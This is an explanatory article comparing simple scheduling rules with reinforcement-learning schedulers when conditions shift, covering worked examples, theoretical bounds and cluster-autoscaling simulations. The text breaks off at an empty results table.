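# Simple Heuristics and Reinforcement-Learning Agents in Operational Scheduling: How They Behave Outside the Training Distribution

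## Scheduling rules, learned schedulers and the training distribution

Operational scheduling means deciding which job, vehicle, train or computing task gets which resource, and when. A factory assigns parts to machines, a railway assigns trains to stretches of track, and a data centre assigns programs to servers. Organisations make many of these decisions with short fixed rules and others with optimisation software. Since the 1990s, researchers have also built schedulers using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Most recent RL schedulers are neural networks. Such a network can beat a rule by a wide margin on problems that resemble those it was trained on, but conditions change after training, for example when orders grow or regulators add safety checks. Anyone choosing between a rule and a network needs to know how each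 behaves after such a change and how much each costs to maintain.

### One machine, three jobs

A scheduling problem consists of jobs with known or estimated durations, a set of resources, constraints on what may run where and in what order, and an objective, which is a number to minimize. For example, suppose one machine has three jobs of 2, 4 and 9 hours, all waiting at the start, and the objective is the sum of their completion times. If the jobs run from shortest to longest, they finish at hours 2, 6 and 15, and the sum is 23. If they run from longest to shortest, they finish at hours 9, 13 and 15, and the sum is 37.

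The second schedule's sum of completion times is 61% higher than the first's, which is provably the lowest possible at 23 hours. This 61% is the second schedule's optimality gap, the percentage by which a solution's objective value exceeds the best known or provably best value. The first job's duration counts three times in the sum because all three completion times include it, while the second job's counts twice and the last job's once. To keep the sum low, the longest job therefore goes last. The makespan, the time from the start of the schedule to its end, is 15 hours in either order, so a manager who cared only about makespan would have no reason to prefer one.

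With several machines, there is usually no such simple answer. In a job shop, each job consists of operations that must run on particular machines in a set order. In a flexible job shop, several machines can do the same operation, so the scheduler must also choose which one to use. Minimising makespan in these shops is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance (every concrete problem of the type) exactly without computing time exploding as instances grow. Practitioners therefore settle for schedules that are good enough and can be computed in time.

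### Rules, solvers and learned schedulers

A dispatching rule ranks the waiting jobs by a simple score and starts the top one whenever a machine becomes free. Examples include shortest processing time (SPT), which gave 23 in the example, and first in, first out. A rule builds its schedule in one pass and never revises a choice. Dispatching rules are a type of scheduling heuristic, a fixed procedure that gives a good but not provably best schedule with little computation.

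A search-based solver also contains nothing learned, but it improves a schedule by exploring many alternatives, for seconds or hours, and some solvers can prove that no better schedule exists. A learned scheduler uses a trained neural network as its policy, the mapping from what a scheduler observes to what it does. A dispatching rule is also a policy, but it is written by hand.

Papers often group rules and solvers together as "heuristics" or "classical methods", which matters when reading their results. Zhang, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *SLAB*, ran rules, a solver and a learned scheduler on the same orders for a simulated factory that builds room-sized housing modules on 25 stations. The learned scheduler had trained only on orders of 10 modules. The solver, CP-SAT, had four processor cores and 300 seconds for each small order and 600 for each large one.

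| Method | Mean makespan, 10 modules (hours) | Mean makespan, 80 modules (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| SPT rule | 216.0 | 620.3 |
| CP-SAT from an empty start | 203.2 | 724.5 |
| CP-SAT starting from the SPT schedule | 203.2 | 617.1 |
| SLAB learned scheduler | 211.3 | 570.3 |
| CP-SAT starting from the SLAB schedule | not run | 563.9 |

On small orders, the solver performs best and the network beats the rule by about 2%. On large orders, the network performs best, and the solver that starts from scratch finishes well behind the one-pass rule because ten minutes is too short for it. A paper that compared its network with only one of these methods could have reported either a win or a loss, depending on the method. The processing times are the researchers' estimates rather than factory measurements, so the change in ranking between small and large orders is more reliable than the exact hours.

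The best result at 80 modules comes from a solver that starts from the network's schedule. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, classify such combined systems by which component has binding control over the schedule. In a solver-led system, the network only provides suggestions, such as a starting schedule that the solver may overwrite. In a model-led system, the network's choices are final, and other components only decode or check them. In some systems, control is shared. The network fixes certain choices permanently and a solver makes the rest, so the solver's proof of optimality covers only the choices that the network left open.

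Learned schedulers also overlap with search. The network scores every available choice. With greedy decoding, it takes the highest-scoring choice at each step and builds one schedule in a single pass, as a rule does. With sampling, it draws many schedules according to the scores and keeps the best, which is a form of search. Sampling gave the shorter makespan in 14 of 16 configurations in *Dual Representation Enhanced Diffusion Policy for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), so it matters which method a study used and how many samples it drew.

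### How a reinforcement-learning scheduler is built

Decima is an early, clear example of a learned scheduler. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a scheduler for clusters that run Spark, a system that splits each computing job into stages. Spark runs the tasks of a stage in parallel on worker processes called executors.

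Decima's observation, the input to its network, contains five numbers for each stage, including the number of tasks remaining, their average duration and the number of executors working on the stage. A graph neural network condenses these numbers along the dependencies between stages. It uses the same small operations at every stage, so it can handle any number of jobs. Whenever a stage finishes or a job arrives, Decima takes an action, which consists of choosing the stage to run next and an upper limit on the executors for that stage's job.

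The reward turns the objective into feedback after each action. Decima's reward after action *k* is

r_k = −(t_k − t_{k−1}) × J_k

where t_k is the time of the action and J_k is the number of jobs in the system since the previous one. This looks unrelated to completion times until one applies it to the three jobs above. With the shortest first, three jobs are present for 2 hours, two for 4 hours and one for 9 hours, so the penalties add up to 6 + 8 + 9 = 23, the sum of the completion times. Longest first gives 37. A policy that collects the smallest total penalty is therefore also the policy with the shortest average completion time.

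An untrained network makes terrible decisions, so it practises in a simulator. Mao and colleagues built theirs from measurements of a real Spark cluster and included awkward details such as the two or three seconds that a new executor needs to start. Training runs through many simulated episodes, and after them an algorithm called REINFORCE adjusts the network's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α Σ_k ∇_θ log π_θ(s_k, a_k) × (Σ_{k′≥k} r_{k′} − b_k)

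Here π_θ(s_k, a_k) is the probability that the policy takes action a_k in state s_k, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The bracketed term is the reward collected from step *k* onward minus a baseline b_k, the usual reward from that point. If the rewards were better than usual, the action becomes more probable. Mao and colleagues computed the baseline only from episodes with the same sequence of job arrivals, because otherwise higher rewards caused by a lull in arrivals would have been credited to the scheduling.

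After training, the policy's parameters stay fixed until somebody retrains it. The policy takes less than 15 milliseconds on average to turn the state of the cluster into a decision, using what it learned in the simulator.

Other designs use different actions and rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (2026), the network chooses among ten combinations of named dispatching rules, five for ordering jobs and two for picking machines, instead of choosing a job and a machine directly. This makes training converge more easily and keeps each decision readable. Makespan is hard to learn from because its true value is known only once the schedule is complete. *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026) lists a common substitute, the change in the makespan of the partial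 schedule after each action, R(s, a) = C_max(s) − C_max(s′).

*RESCHED* (2026) compares the change-in-makespan reward with one based on a lower bound, a running estimate that the final makespan can never fall below. Training with either reward produced a reasonable policy. The change-in-makespan reward did slightly better on new artificial problems but significantly worse on public benchmark problems, which the paper interprets as overfitting to the artificial problems used in training.

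### The training distribution and departures from it

The training distribution is the range of situations in a learned scheduler's training and how often each occurred. For Decima, it consists of the job types, arrival rates and cluster sizes that the simulator produced. A situation is out of distribution if it differs from the training situations in size, structure, load, constraints or objective. The equivalent of training for a rule is calibration, in which somebody sets its few parameters to suit the operation, such as a target utilisation of 70%. Distribution shift is a change between the situations used for training or calibration and those that occur in use. A rule with a threshold can therefore become out of date too, although SPT has no parameters to calibrate.

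Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, pin the idea down by factoring a single step of interaction:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

The letters stand for the state, the observation, the action, the next state and the reward. A shift occurs when at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors changes, either between training and deployment or during operation. In scheduling, a bigger order changes the starting state, a new waiting time between operations changes how one state follows from another, and a new objective changes the reward. A faulty sensor would change the observation, but none of the studies Wibowo and colleagues selected tested shifts in the observation.

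Larger instances are the most familiar case. *Deep Learning for Unrelated-Machines Scheduling* (2025) compares a neural network with a dispatching rule on machines that differ in how fast they handle each job, using 10,000 simulated problems for each combination of job and machine numbers. For up to 100 jobs and 10 machines, the rule's schedules cost 22% more on average. At around 12 machines, the two performed about equally. In the module factory, however, the learned scheduler's advantage over SPT grew from 2.2% at its training size to 8.1% at eight times that size.

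A change in shop structure changes the routes that jobs may take. In a job shop, each job has its own route, whereas in a flow shop, all jobs pass through the same stages in the same order. Liu and colleagues point out that RESCHED uses one network design for flexible job shops, ordinary job shops and flexible flow shops, but with a separate model trained for each. Reusing the design does not show whether a policy trained for one kind of shop would work in another.

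Mao and colleagues tested how Decima performs when only the load changes. They trained one version on jobs that arrived every 75 seconds on average and tested it with arrivals every 45 seconds. The average job took 104.8 seconds, 15% longer than the 91.2 seconds under the best hand-written heuristic. The same network design trained at the 45-second rate averaged 65.4 seconds, 28% less than the heuristic. The spread around each average was wide, between 24 and 38 seconds. The researchers had also optimised the heuristic's one tuning factor over 41 values, so the test compared a network trained for the wrong load with a carefully tuned rule.

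New constraints are harder for every method to handle. In the module factory, fresh concrete has to cure for 24 to 48 hours before the next operation on that module, although the station is free in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues took three existing networks trained without such waits, used them to generate schedules that ignored curing, and then delayed operations until every wait was met. The repaired schedules were 42% to 133% longer than those the same networks produced when each decision used the true ready times, which include curing. For 80-module orders, schedules from a network called DANIEL took 1,327.7 hours after repair, compared with 571.0 hours when it used the true ready times.

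The network was the same in both runs, and its 571.0 is close to the 570.3 of the policy trained with waits. At this size, then, nearly all the damage came from the program around the network, which released modules too early, rather than from the network's parameters. Rules fail in the same way. On one five-module order, a first-in, first-out plan that ignored the waits took 243 hours after repair, compared with 206 when the rule observed them.

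A change of objective calls for different scheduling in the same shop. When Mao and colleagues trained Decima to minimise makespan instead of average completion time, it stopped rushing small jobs through and let many jobs finish together at the end. A frozen policy cannot adapt to a new objective unless its designers made the objective an input, as they did in a few systems. To adapt a rule, somebody rewrites the score it uses to rank jobs. If the 9-hour job in the first example is due at hour 9 and the other two at hour 15, shortest-first finishes it six hours late, while sorting by due date finishes all three on time.

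Designers can deliberately widen the training distribution. A version of Decima trained on a mixture of arrival rates averaged 82.3 seconds at the 45-second rate, which was better than the heuristic but worse than the specialist. *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no such loss from wider training for a power plant that stores electricity by pumping water uphill. One learned component plans the day ahead and another carries out the plan. On the planner's own schedules, the second component earned $261 a day more when it had also trained on seven classes of artificial schedules than when it had trained on the planner's schedules alone.

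Researchers have studied these five kinds of shift very unevenly. Liu and colleagues found direct evidence mainly for larger instances of the same type of problem, along with some tests of changed processing times. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depends on which component changes, so good results on instances ten times the training size are no evidence of how a method will handle a new constraint.

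### How large the networks are

Many published learned schedulers are small compared with the networks behind chatbots, which have billions of parameters. Decima has 12,736 parameters and takes up 50 kilobytes. DANIEL has 28,834, and an older graph network that Zhang and colleagues tested in the module factory has 204,250. *PLAN* (2026) describes a scheduler of 68 kilobytes, about half the size of DANIEL. Its text gives 13,560 parameters, but its stated reduction of 53.16% from DANIEL fits the 13,506 that Zhang and colleagues report.

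Such a scheduler is large only in comparison with the rule it competes with. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with two layers of 256 units to a rule whose main setting is a 70% target for processor use. With the paper's six inputs and five actions, a policy network of that size has roughly 69,000 parameters. An engineer can read the rule's target and change it in a minute. None of the network's parameters means anything on its own, so an engineer who wants different behaviour usually has to change the training and rerun it.

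### Cost, gaps, violations and the worst case

A schedule's objective value may be hours of makespan, dollars of server rent or the sum of completion times. The optimality gap puts objective values from different instances on one scale, but it depends on the reference schedule. On large problems nobody knows the best schedule, so researchers use the best one that a solver found within a time limit. *Dual Representation Enhanced Diffusion Policy for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* reports several negative gaps because the network's schedules were shorter than those a solver returned within its limit of 1,800 seconds. A negative gap means that the network found a better schedule than that solver did within its time limit, but the network's schedule may still be far from the best possible.

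A service violation is a time step in which the system breaks a promised limit on delay or errors. Cost alone can be misleading, because a program that always runs exactly one server has the lowest possible bill but gives its users errors every busy hour. The worst case, meaning the highest cost or longest delay across all the situations tested, matters most where a single failure does lasting harm.

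Most studies report averages, which can hide failures. Suppose a learned scheduler costs 10% less than a rule on nine days out of ten and 60% more on the tenth. It still costs 3% less on average, but a dispatcher may reasonably prefer the rule because of the tenth day. Some operations keep a simple, trusted policy as a fallback for when the learned one is judged unreliable, but an average doesn't show when to switch. Results for individual cases are more informative. In the module factory, the learned scheduler beat SPT on every one of the 80-module orders, which is much stronger evidence than its mean lead of 8.1%.

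The training measure can also miss behavior that causes problems outside training. Mao and colleagues found that if every training episode ended at a predictable time, Decima could learn to put off large jobs until after the end, because jobs still waiting then added no further penalty. This strategy is optimal over a fixed period, but on a running cluster, where new jobs keep arriving, it left some large jobs waiting indefinitely. They fixed the problem by ending episodes at random times.

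## What theory says about simple rules when conditions change

Four theoretical arguments address whether a short rule should cope better than a trained network when conditions change. First, some rules have a worst-case guarantee that holds for any set of jobs. Second, rules have few parameters, which makes them harder to overfit. Third, there is a limit to how much any fixed policy can lose when the mix of jobs shifts. Fourth, learned predictions can be combined with a rule so that a bad prediction does only limited damage. All four arguments depend on assumptions that often fail in real operations.

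### Graham's bound

List scheduling is a simple way to run jobs on several identical machines. The scheduler keeps the jobs in a list and, whenever a machine becomes free, starts the first job on the list that is ready. SPT and other dispatching rules with fixed scores work this way. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, proved that on m machines the makespan of a list schedule is at most 2 − 1/m times the shortest possible makespan, whatever the order of the list.

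For jobs that don't have to wait for one another, the proof takes a few lines. Let job k, with length p_k, be the last to finish, and let t be the time at which it starts. No machine was idle before t, because an idle machine would have started job k earlier. The machines therefore did at least m × t hours of work on the other jobs, so t is at most (Σp − p_k)/m, where Σp is the total length of all the jobs. Even the best schedule needs at least Σp/m hours, since m machines have to share the work, and at least p_k hours, since one of them has to run job k. If OPT is the shortest possible makespan, then

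makespan = t + p_k ≤ Σp/m + (1 − 1/m) p_k ≤ (2 − 1/m) OPT

Jobs of 1, 1 and 2 hours on two machines reach this limit. If the short jobs come first on the list, each takes a machine for an hour, and the long job runs from hour 1 to hour 3. If the long job comes first, the short jobs run one after the other on the other machine, and all the work finishes at hour 2. The first schedule takes 3/2 times as long as the second, which equals the limit of 2 − 1/m for m = 2 machines. SPT, which was best on one machine, produces the worse list here. Longest first has a better guarantee for independent jobs, 4/3 − 1/(3m), but the scheduler has to know the job lengths in advance.

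The proof assumes nothing about where the jobs come from, so the factor stays the same if the load doubles or every job is new. The guarantee holds for any rule, simple or complex, that never leaves a machine idle while a job is waiting. A neural network that picks the next job for each free machine, and has no option to leave the machine idle, therefore has the same guarantee even before training.

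Graham's main theorem deals with changed conditions directly. Suppose that a set of jobs, some of which must wait for others, takes ω hours on m machines. Somebody then shortens some jobs, drops some of the waiting requirements, reorders the list or changes the number of machines to m′. The new makespan ω′ satisfies

ω′/ω ≤ 1 + (m − 1)/m′

This ratio can exceed 1 even when jobs get shorter or a machine is added. In a textbook example, nine jobs, in list order, last 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 hours. Job 9 must wait for job 1, and jobs 5 to 8 must wait for job 4.

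| Conditions | Makespan (hours) |
|---|---|
| Three machines | 12 |
| Four machines | 15 |
| Three machines, every job an hour shorter | 13 |
| Three machines, jobs 5 and 6 no longer wait for job 4 | 16 |

With a fourth machine, job 4 starts immediately instead of at hour 2, and jobs 5 to 8 become ready earlier. By hour 3, when job 9 becomes ready, those four jobs occupy all four machines, so job 9, the longest, has to wait until hour 6. Adding the machine made the schedule 25% longer, even though the rule worked as designed. The theorem allows an increase of up to 50% in this case.

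The guarantee applies to a model in which any machine can do any job. The proof doesn't carry over to the simulated factory for housing modules, because the stations there aren't interchangeable and a station can stand idle while the last module cures. A different model needs a new proof, such as the one in *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints* (Garey and Graham, 1975) for jobs that also compete for limited resources.

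Graham's factor is also too coarse to settle most comparisons. It is 1.96 for 25 identical machines, whereas the learned scheduler and the SPT rule in the module factory differed by only 2% to 8%. Graham wrote that very little work had been done on how typical the near-worst cases are. The only simulation result he gave was a ratio of around 1.1.

### Few parameters and overfitting

A rule with one or two settings can't fit the accidents of its calibration data as closely as a network with thousands of parameters can. Statisticians analyse this by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

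error = bias² + variance + noise

If a method is calibrated on many different samples of data, its predictions will differ from sample to sample. Bias is the gap between their average and the truth, and variance is how widely they scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible method has low bias because it can represent almost any pattern, but it tends to have high variance because it also picks up patterns that exist only in its own sample.

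Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials, curves that become more flexible as their degree rises, to random samples of 30 observations. Higher-degree polynomials fitted the samples better, but the error on new observations was lowest at degree 4 and rose at higher degrees.

The two psychologists use the same reasoning to explain why people's rules of thumb can beat more elaborate methods. They review 20 studies in which each method judged which of two objects scored higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. A rule called take-the-best checks cues in order of reliability and bases its choice on the first one that distinguishes the two objects. It used 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for multiple regression. Regression fit the data used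 to build it more closely, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately.

Which method performs best depends heavily on how researchers run the test. An earlier comparison by Chater and colleagues found that neural networks and other complex methods outperformed take-the-best when there was plenty of training data, but the test set included the training examples, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton repeated the comparison using only unseen examples, take-the-best came out ahead at every sample size.

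Simple rules don't always perform better in such comparisons. In one artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, take-the-best performed worse than a more computationally demanding version that accounted for dependencies between cues, even though take-the-best had no bias there. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that the outcome depends on the environment and the sample size as well as the rule.

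The variance argument for simple rules is weaker against many learned schedulers, because a simulator like Decima's can generate enough episodes to make the variance from sampling small. Extra episodes don't correct errors in the simulator itself. Statistical overfitting is a bigger danger when a network learns from a few months of an operation's own records.

In *VC Theory for Inventory Policies*, Xie, Ma and Xin (2024) work out the overfitting argument exactly for the related problem of when to reorder stock and how much to order. Ideas from their approach have since been put into use for this problem. They compare three families of rules. A base-stock policy restocks to a fixed level S every period. An (s, S) policy waits until stock has fallen to s and then orders up to S, which saves money if every order carries a fixed charge. A time-varying base-stock policy has a separate level for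 each of T periods.

For each policy family, the learner picks the policy with the lowest average cost on N past demand sequences. The generalisation error is the largest amount by which any policy in the family has a higher expected cost on new sequences than its average cost on the training sequences. All costs are averages per period.

| Family | Parameters | Expected generalisation error |
|---|---|---|
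| Base-stock, S | 1 | proportional to √(1/N) |
| (s, S) | 2 | at most proportional to √(log T / N), and nearly that large in the worst case |
| Time-varying base-stock (no fixed charge per order) | T | proportional to √(1/N) |

These results rely on VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) theory, which measures a family of policies by the largest number of demand sequences on which the family can produce every pattern of low and high cost. A family that can do this on many sequences can also fit chance patterns in the data. For a single base-stock level, cost falls and then rises as the level increases, so the levels that keep the cost of one sequence low form an interval. With three sequences, the six ends of the intervals divide the range of possible levels into at most seven pieces, and the pattern of low and high cost is the same throughout each piece. Three sequences have eight possible patterns, so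 the family cannot produce them all, and its measure is at most 2 however long the sequences are.

The number of parameters in a policy family is a poor guide to its error. The error of the family with T parameters doesn't grow with T, but the two-parameter family's error does, because a tiny change in the gap between s and S can shift every later order. These rates leave out constant factors, though, and in the paper's simulations with no fixed charge, the time-varying policies lost the most from limited data and the single-level policies lost the least.

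Xie and colleagues also simulated learning from 2 to 20 demand sequences. A one-parameter version of (s, S), with the gap between s and S set by a standard formula, usually did better up to a critical number of sequences, beyond which the full two-parameter version did better. With a lower fixed charge, the formula was a poor approximation and the simpler version lost its advantage almost everywhere. So even when conditions stay the same, a simpler rule is better only if the sample is small and the restriction is reasonably chosen.

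All of this concerns new samples from the same distribution. Xie and colleagues allow any correlation in demand within a sequence, but new sequences must come from the same source as the training sequences. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the bias–variance dilemma*, claim more broadly that heuristics help organisms make accurate inferences in an environment that may also be changing. The bias–variance decomposition doesn't establish that. If the truth moves after calibration, the variance of the predictions stays the same, but their bias is now the distance to the new truth.

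Suppose the right utilisation target for a computing cluster is 70%. A rule of thumb always gives 68%, so its squared error is 4. An estimate from data averages 70% with a variance of 9, so its expected squared error is 9 and the rule is better. If the right target falls to 60%, the errors become 64 for the rule and 109 for the estimate, so the rule is still better. If the target rises to 80%, the errors are 144 for the rule and 109 for the estimate, so the estimate is better. The rule's lack of variance helps in both cases, but which method is more accurate depends on the direction of the change.

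### How much a shift can cost

A short calculation limits the effect of a shift on any fixed policy. Let P be the old distribution of job sequences and Q the new one, and let c(x) be the policy's cost on sequence x, which always lies between 0 and C. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

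The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no sequence can occur under both. The change in expected cost satisfies

|E_Q[c] − E_P[c]| ≤ C × TV(P, Q)

This holds because the change equals Σ_x (Q(x) − P(x)) c(x). The sequences that become more likely gain a total probability of TV(P, Q), and each costs at most C, so they add at most C × TV(P, Q). The sequences that become less likely lose the same total probability, so they subtract at most the same amount.

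Suppose that a depot has ordinary days and rush days, and that its contract caps the cost of delays at $500 a day. The share of rush days rises from 10% to 30%. The distance between the old and new distributions is 0.2, so no fixed policy's expected cost can change by more than $100 a day. Here are two invented policies:

| Policy | Cost on an ordinary day | Cost on a rush day | Average with 10% rush days | Average with 30% rush days |
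|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | $100 | $200 | $110 | $130 |
| Network | $80 | $300 | $102 | $146 |

The network starts $8 a day cheaper than the rule and ends $16 a day more expensive. Distribution shift makes the rule worse too, and the $100 limit applies to both because the proof depends only on a policy's range of costs.

In this example, the rule's average cost rises less because its costs on the two kinds of day are closer together. Subtracting a policy's lowest cost from all its costs doesn't alter the change in the average, so we can replace C with the gap between the policy's highest and lowest costs. The limit then becomes $20 for the rule and $44 for the network, which are the actual increases. If a policy costs nearly the same in every situation, its average cost will change little when conditions shift, but a rule's costs aren't necessarily this even just because it is short. To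 find out, someone has to run the rule in the different situations and compare the costs.

A change in conditions can affect the ranking of policies more easily than their costs. The difference between two policies' costs can range from −C to C, so the cheaper policy is guaranteed to stay cheaper only if its lead is larger than 2C × TV(P, Q). With a lead of $8 and a cap C of $500, TV(P, Q) would have to stay below 0.008, which means less than one day in a hundred changing type.

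The bound is useless for large shifts, and shifts in whole sequences are often large. Suppose a day has 100 independent jobs and the probability of a long job rises from 10% to 30%. For one job, the distance is 0.2. For the whole day it is about 0.99, because almost every new day has more long jobs than almost every old one. The bound then permits a change of nearly C. If a factory trained its scheduler on orders of 10 modules and now receives only orders of 80, the distance is 1 and the bound gives no information. The bound also assumes that the scheduler performs equally well on a given sequence before and after the shift. A new constraint such as curing time breaks this assumption because the same order then takes longer.

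The shift bound and the generalisation error can be added together. If a policy is chosen from some family on training data, then

expected cost under new conditions ≤ average cost in training + generalisation error + C × TV(P, Q)

Choosing a simpler family of policies usually lowers the generalisation error, though it sometimes worsens performance in training, and it does not change the last term. With enough simulated data, a network's generalisation error can also be small, and then having few parameters gives the rule little advantage.

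### Scheduling with predictions

Learning can also play a smaller part, with a model predicting how long each job will take and a rule making the schedule. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) analyses this approach for one machine with all jobs waiting at the start. The scheduler finds out a job's true length only when the job finishes. It can interrupt and resume jobs without penalty, and it aims to minimise the sum of completion times.

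Without predictions of job length, the best deterministic guarantee comes from round robin, which divides the machine's time equally among the unfinished jobs. Its sum of completion times is never more than twice the best possible. With predictions, the scheduler can run the jobs in order of predicted length, shortest first. This is optimal if the predictions are right, but if they are wrong, no constant factor limits how far the sum can exceed the best possible.

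As a compromise, preferential round robin gives a fraction λ of the machine's time to the unfinished job with the shortest predicted length and divides the rest equally among all unfinished jobs, including that one. Kumar and colleagues measure its consistency, which is the worst ratio of its sum of completion times to the best possible sum when the predictions are perfect, and its robustness, which is the worst ratio over all predictions.

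Let n be the number of jobs and η the total prediction error, which adds up the gaps between predicted and actual lengths. If the shortest job lasts at least one unit of time, the ratio is at most

min{ (1/λ)(1 + 2η/n), 2/(1 − λ) }

The two terms come from treating the algorithm as two schedulers that run side by side, one following the predictions at speed λ and the other running round robin at speed 1 − λ. At full speed, the first has a ratio of at most 1 + 2η/n. At speed λ everything takes 1/λ times as long, so this bound becomes (1 + 2η/n)/λ. Round robin's factor of 2 becomes 2/(1 − λ) for the same reason. Work that one scheduler does on a job can only shorten the other's schedule. For perfect predictions, a separate proof lowers the ratio to (1 + λ)/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, preferential round robin therefore has a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 4.

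For example, with nine 1-hour jobs and one 100-hour job, the best schedule runs the long job last, and its completion times sum to 1 + 2 + … + 9 + 109 = 154 hours. A good predictor gets every length right, while a bad one gets the short jobs right but predicts half an hour for the long one.

| Method | Sum with good predictions (hours) | Sum with bad predictions (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the predictions | 154 | 1,045 |
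| Round robin | 199 | 199 |
| Preferential round robin, λ = 0.5 | 169 | 289 |

With good predictions, the guarantee is 1.5 × 154 = 231, and the actual sum is well below it. With bad predictions, η is 99.5, so the first term of the bound is 2 × (1 + 19.9) = 41.8. The second term, 4, is smaller, so the guarantee is 4 × 154 = 616. In the schedule itself, the long job takes 55% of the machine at first and each short job gets 5%, so the short jobs all finish at hour 20. If the scheduler had followed the predictions, no short job would have started until hour 100. The compromise does worse than following the predictions when they are good and worse than ignoring them when they are bad.

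Kumar and colleagues also simulated 50 jobs with lengths from 1 to 22,352 and added random errors to the predictions. Following the predictions worked very well when the errors were small, but performance deteriorated quickly as they grew. Preferential round robin with λ = 0.5 was no worse than round robin even when the errors were very large. Random errors are a milder test than the ten-job example, where the error affects the job for which a mistake does the most harm.

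More recent algorithms get the same consistency with much better robustness. If a designer wants a sum within 4% of the best when predictions are perfect, preferential round robin can guarantee only a factor of 27 when they are bad. Li, Christianson and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, give an algorithm that guarantees about 5.6 and prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee less than 5 for every number of jobs. In general, if the consistency is 1 + ε, the old robustness guarantee is 2 + 1/ε, the new one is ½ + √(5/4 + 1/ε), and the best possible is at least 1/√ε. Greater trust in the predictor therefore unavoidably weakens the worst-case guarantee, but by far less than the 2018 algorithm suggested.

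These guarantees depend on being able to interrupt jobs freely, and Kumar and colleagues point out that no algorithm has a useful guarantee otherwise. A processor can switch between programs with little delay, but a factory usually can't stop halfway through casting a concrete floor and start another in the same mould.

The side-by-side argument may not hold if a full learned scheduler replaces the predictor, because it requires both schedulers to be monotonic, meaning that the objective being minimized never rises when jobs get shorter. Round robin on one machine is monotonic, but ordinary RL training doesn't ensure that a network is. As the nine-job example showed, even a fixed list on several machines can produce a longer makespan when jobs get shorter. The guarantees also don't transfer to a fallback that takes over when a monitor raises an alarm, because they assume that both schedulers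 run all the time.

### What theory leaves to experiment

Many operations fall outside at least one of these models. A job shop has machines that can't replace one another, and a railway can't interrupt a train without penalty at every point on its route. A rule may still work well outside the model its guarantee assumes, but the guarantee is no longer a reason to expect that.

Even within the model, the method with the best guarantee can have the worst average. Suppose the predictor in the ten-job example makes its bad prediction on one day in a hundred. Following the predictions then gives an average sum of 163 hours, compared with 170 for preferential round robin and 199 for round robin, which reverses their order on a bad day. Following the predictions has the lowest average until bad days make up about 2% of all days, and its average stays below that of plain round robin until about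 5%. Theory can't determine how often the predictor fails in a particular operation, so someone has to measure that and how much time each failure adds.

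## Simulation experiments on computing clusters

Computing clusters are convenient for testing schedulers because operators log every job, and a simulator can replay the logs under different schedulers without delaying anybody's work. Researchers have used simulators to compare how well rules and neural networks decide how many copies of a program to run and which waiting job to start next.

### One step of an autoscaling rule

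Kubernetes is a system that runs programs on clusters. When a program serves requests from users, Kubernetes can run several identical copies, called replicas, and spread the requests among them. Each replica costs money, but too few leave users waiting. A built-in rule, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, sets the number of replicas from processor use:

desired replicas = ⌈current replicas × CPU / 70⌉

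Here CPU is the processor utilisation in per cent, 70 is the target, and the brackets mean rounding up. Zhang, Sun and colleagues made this rule the baseline of RLScale-Bench, the benchmark they present in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*. In their simulator, the rule decides every 15 seconds and keeps between 1 and 10 replicas. A second formula gives the processor use:

CPU = 5 + 0.7 × (requests per minute / replicas)

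With one replica and 100 requests a minute, CPU is 75%. The rule computes 1 × 75/70 = 1.07 and rounds up to 2. Each replica then handles 50 requests a minute, and CPU falls to 40%. The rule now computes 2 × 40/70 = 1.14 and again rounds up to 2, so the number of replicas stays the same.

The rule responds only to load that has already arrived. Suppose traffic jumps from 50 requests a minute to 300 while one replica is running. The CPU reading can't go above 100%, so the rule sets a target of 2 replicas, then 3 at the next decision and 4 at the one after, where it settles. One or two replicas can't handle 300 requests a minute, so the service is overloaded for about half a minute.

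### Six RL algorithms on unfamiliar traffic

Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained six standard RL algorithms to make the same decision. Three (PPO, DQN and A2C) choose directly among five changes, from removing two replicas to adding two. The other three (SAC, TD3 and DDPG) output a number between −1 and 1, which the program converts into one of the five changes. A step with slow responses or an error rate above 5% counts as a service violation. The reward subtracts 1 for each violation and 0.01 for each replica at each step, so one violation counts as much as running a replica for 100 steps.

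Each agent, or trained decision-maker, learned only from "variable" traffic, a random walk between 30 and 250 requests a minute. It then ran for a simulated hour on that pattern and on five others, without retraining. Each algorithm had five networks, trained from different random seeds. The rule and a random policy also ran five times on each pattern, for 240 runs in all. The table gives mean violations for the rule and for PPO and SAC, the two strongest agents, with the standard deviation across the five networks.

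| Traffic (requests per minute) | Violations, rule | Violations, PPO | Violations, SAC | Extra cost over rule, PPO | Extra cost over rule, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
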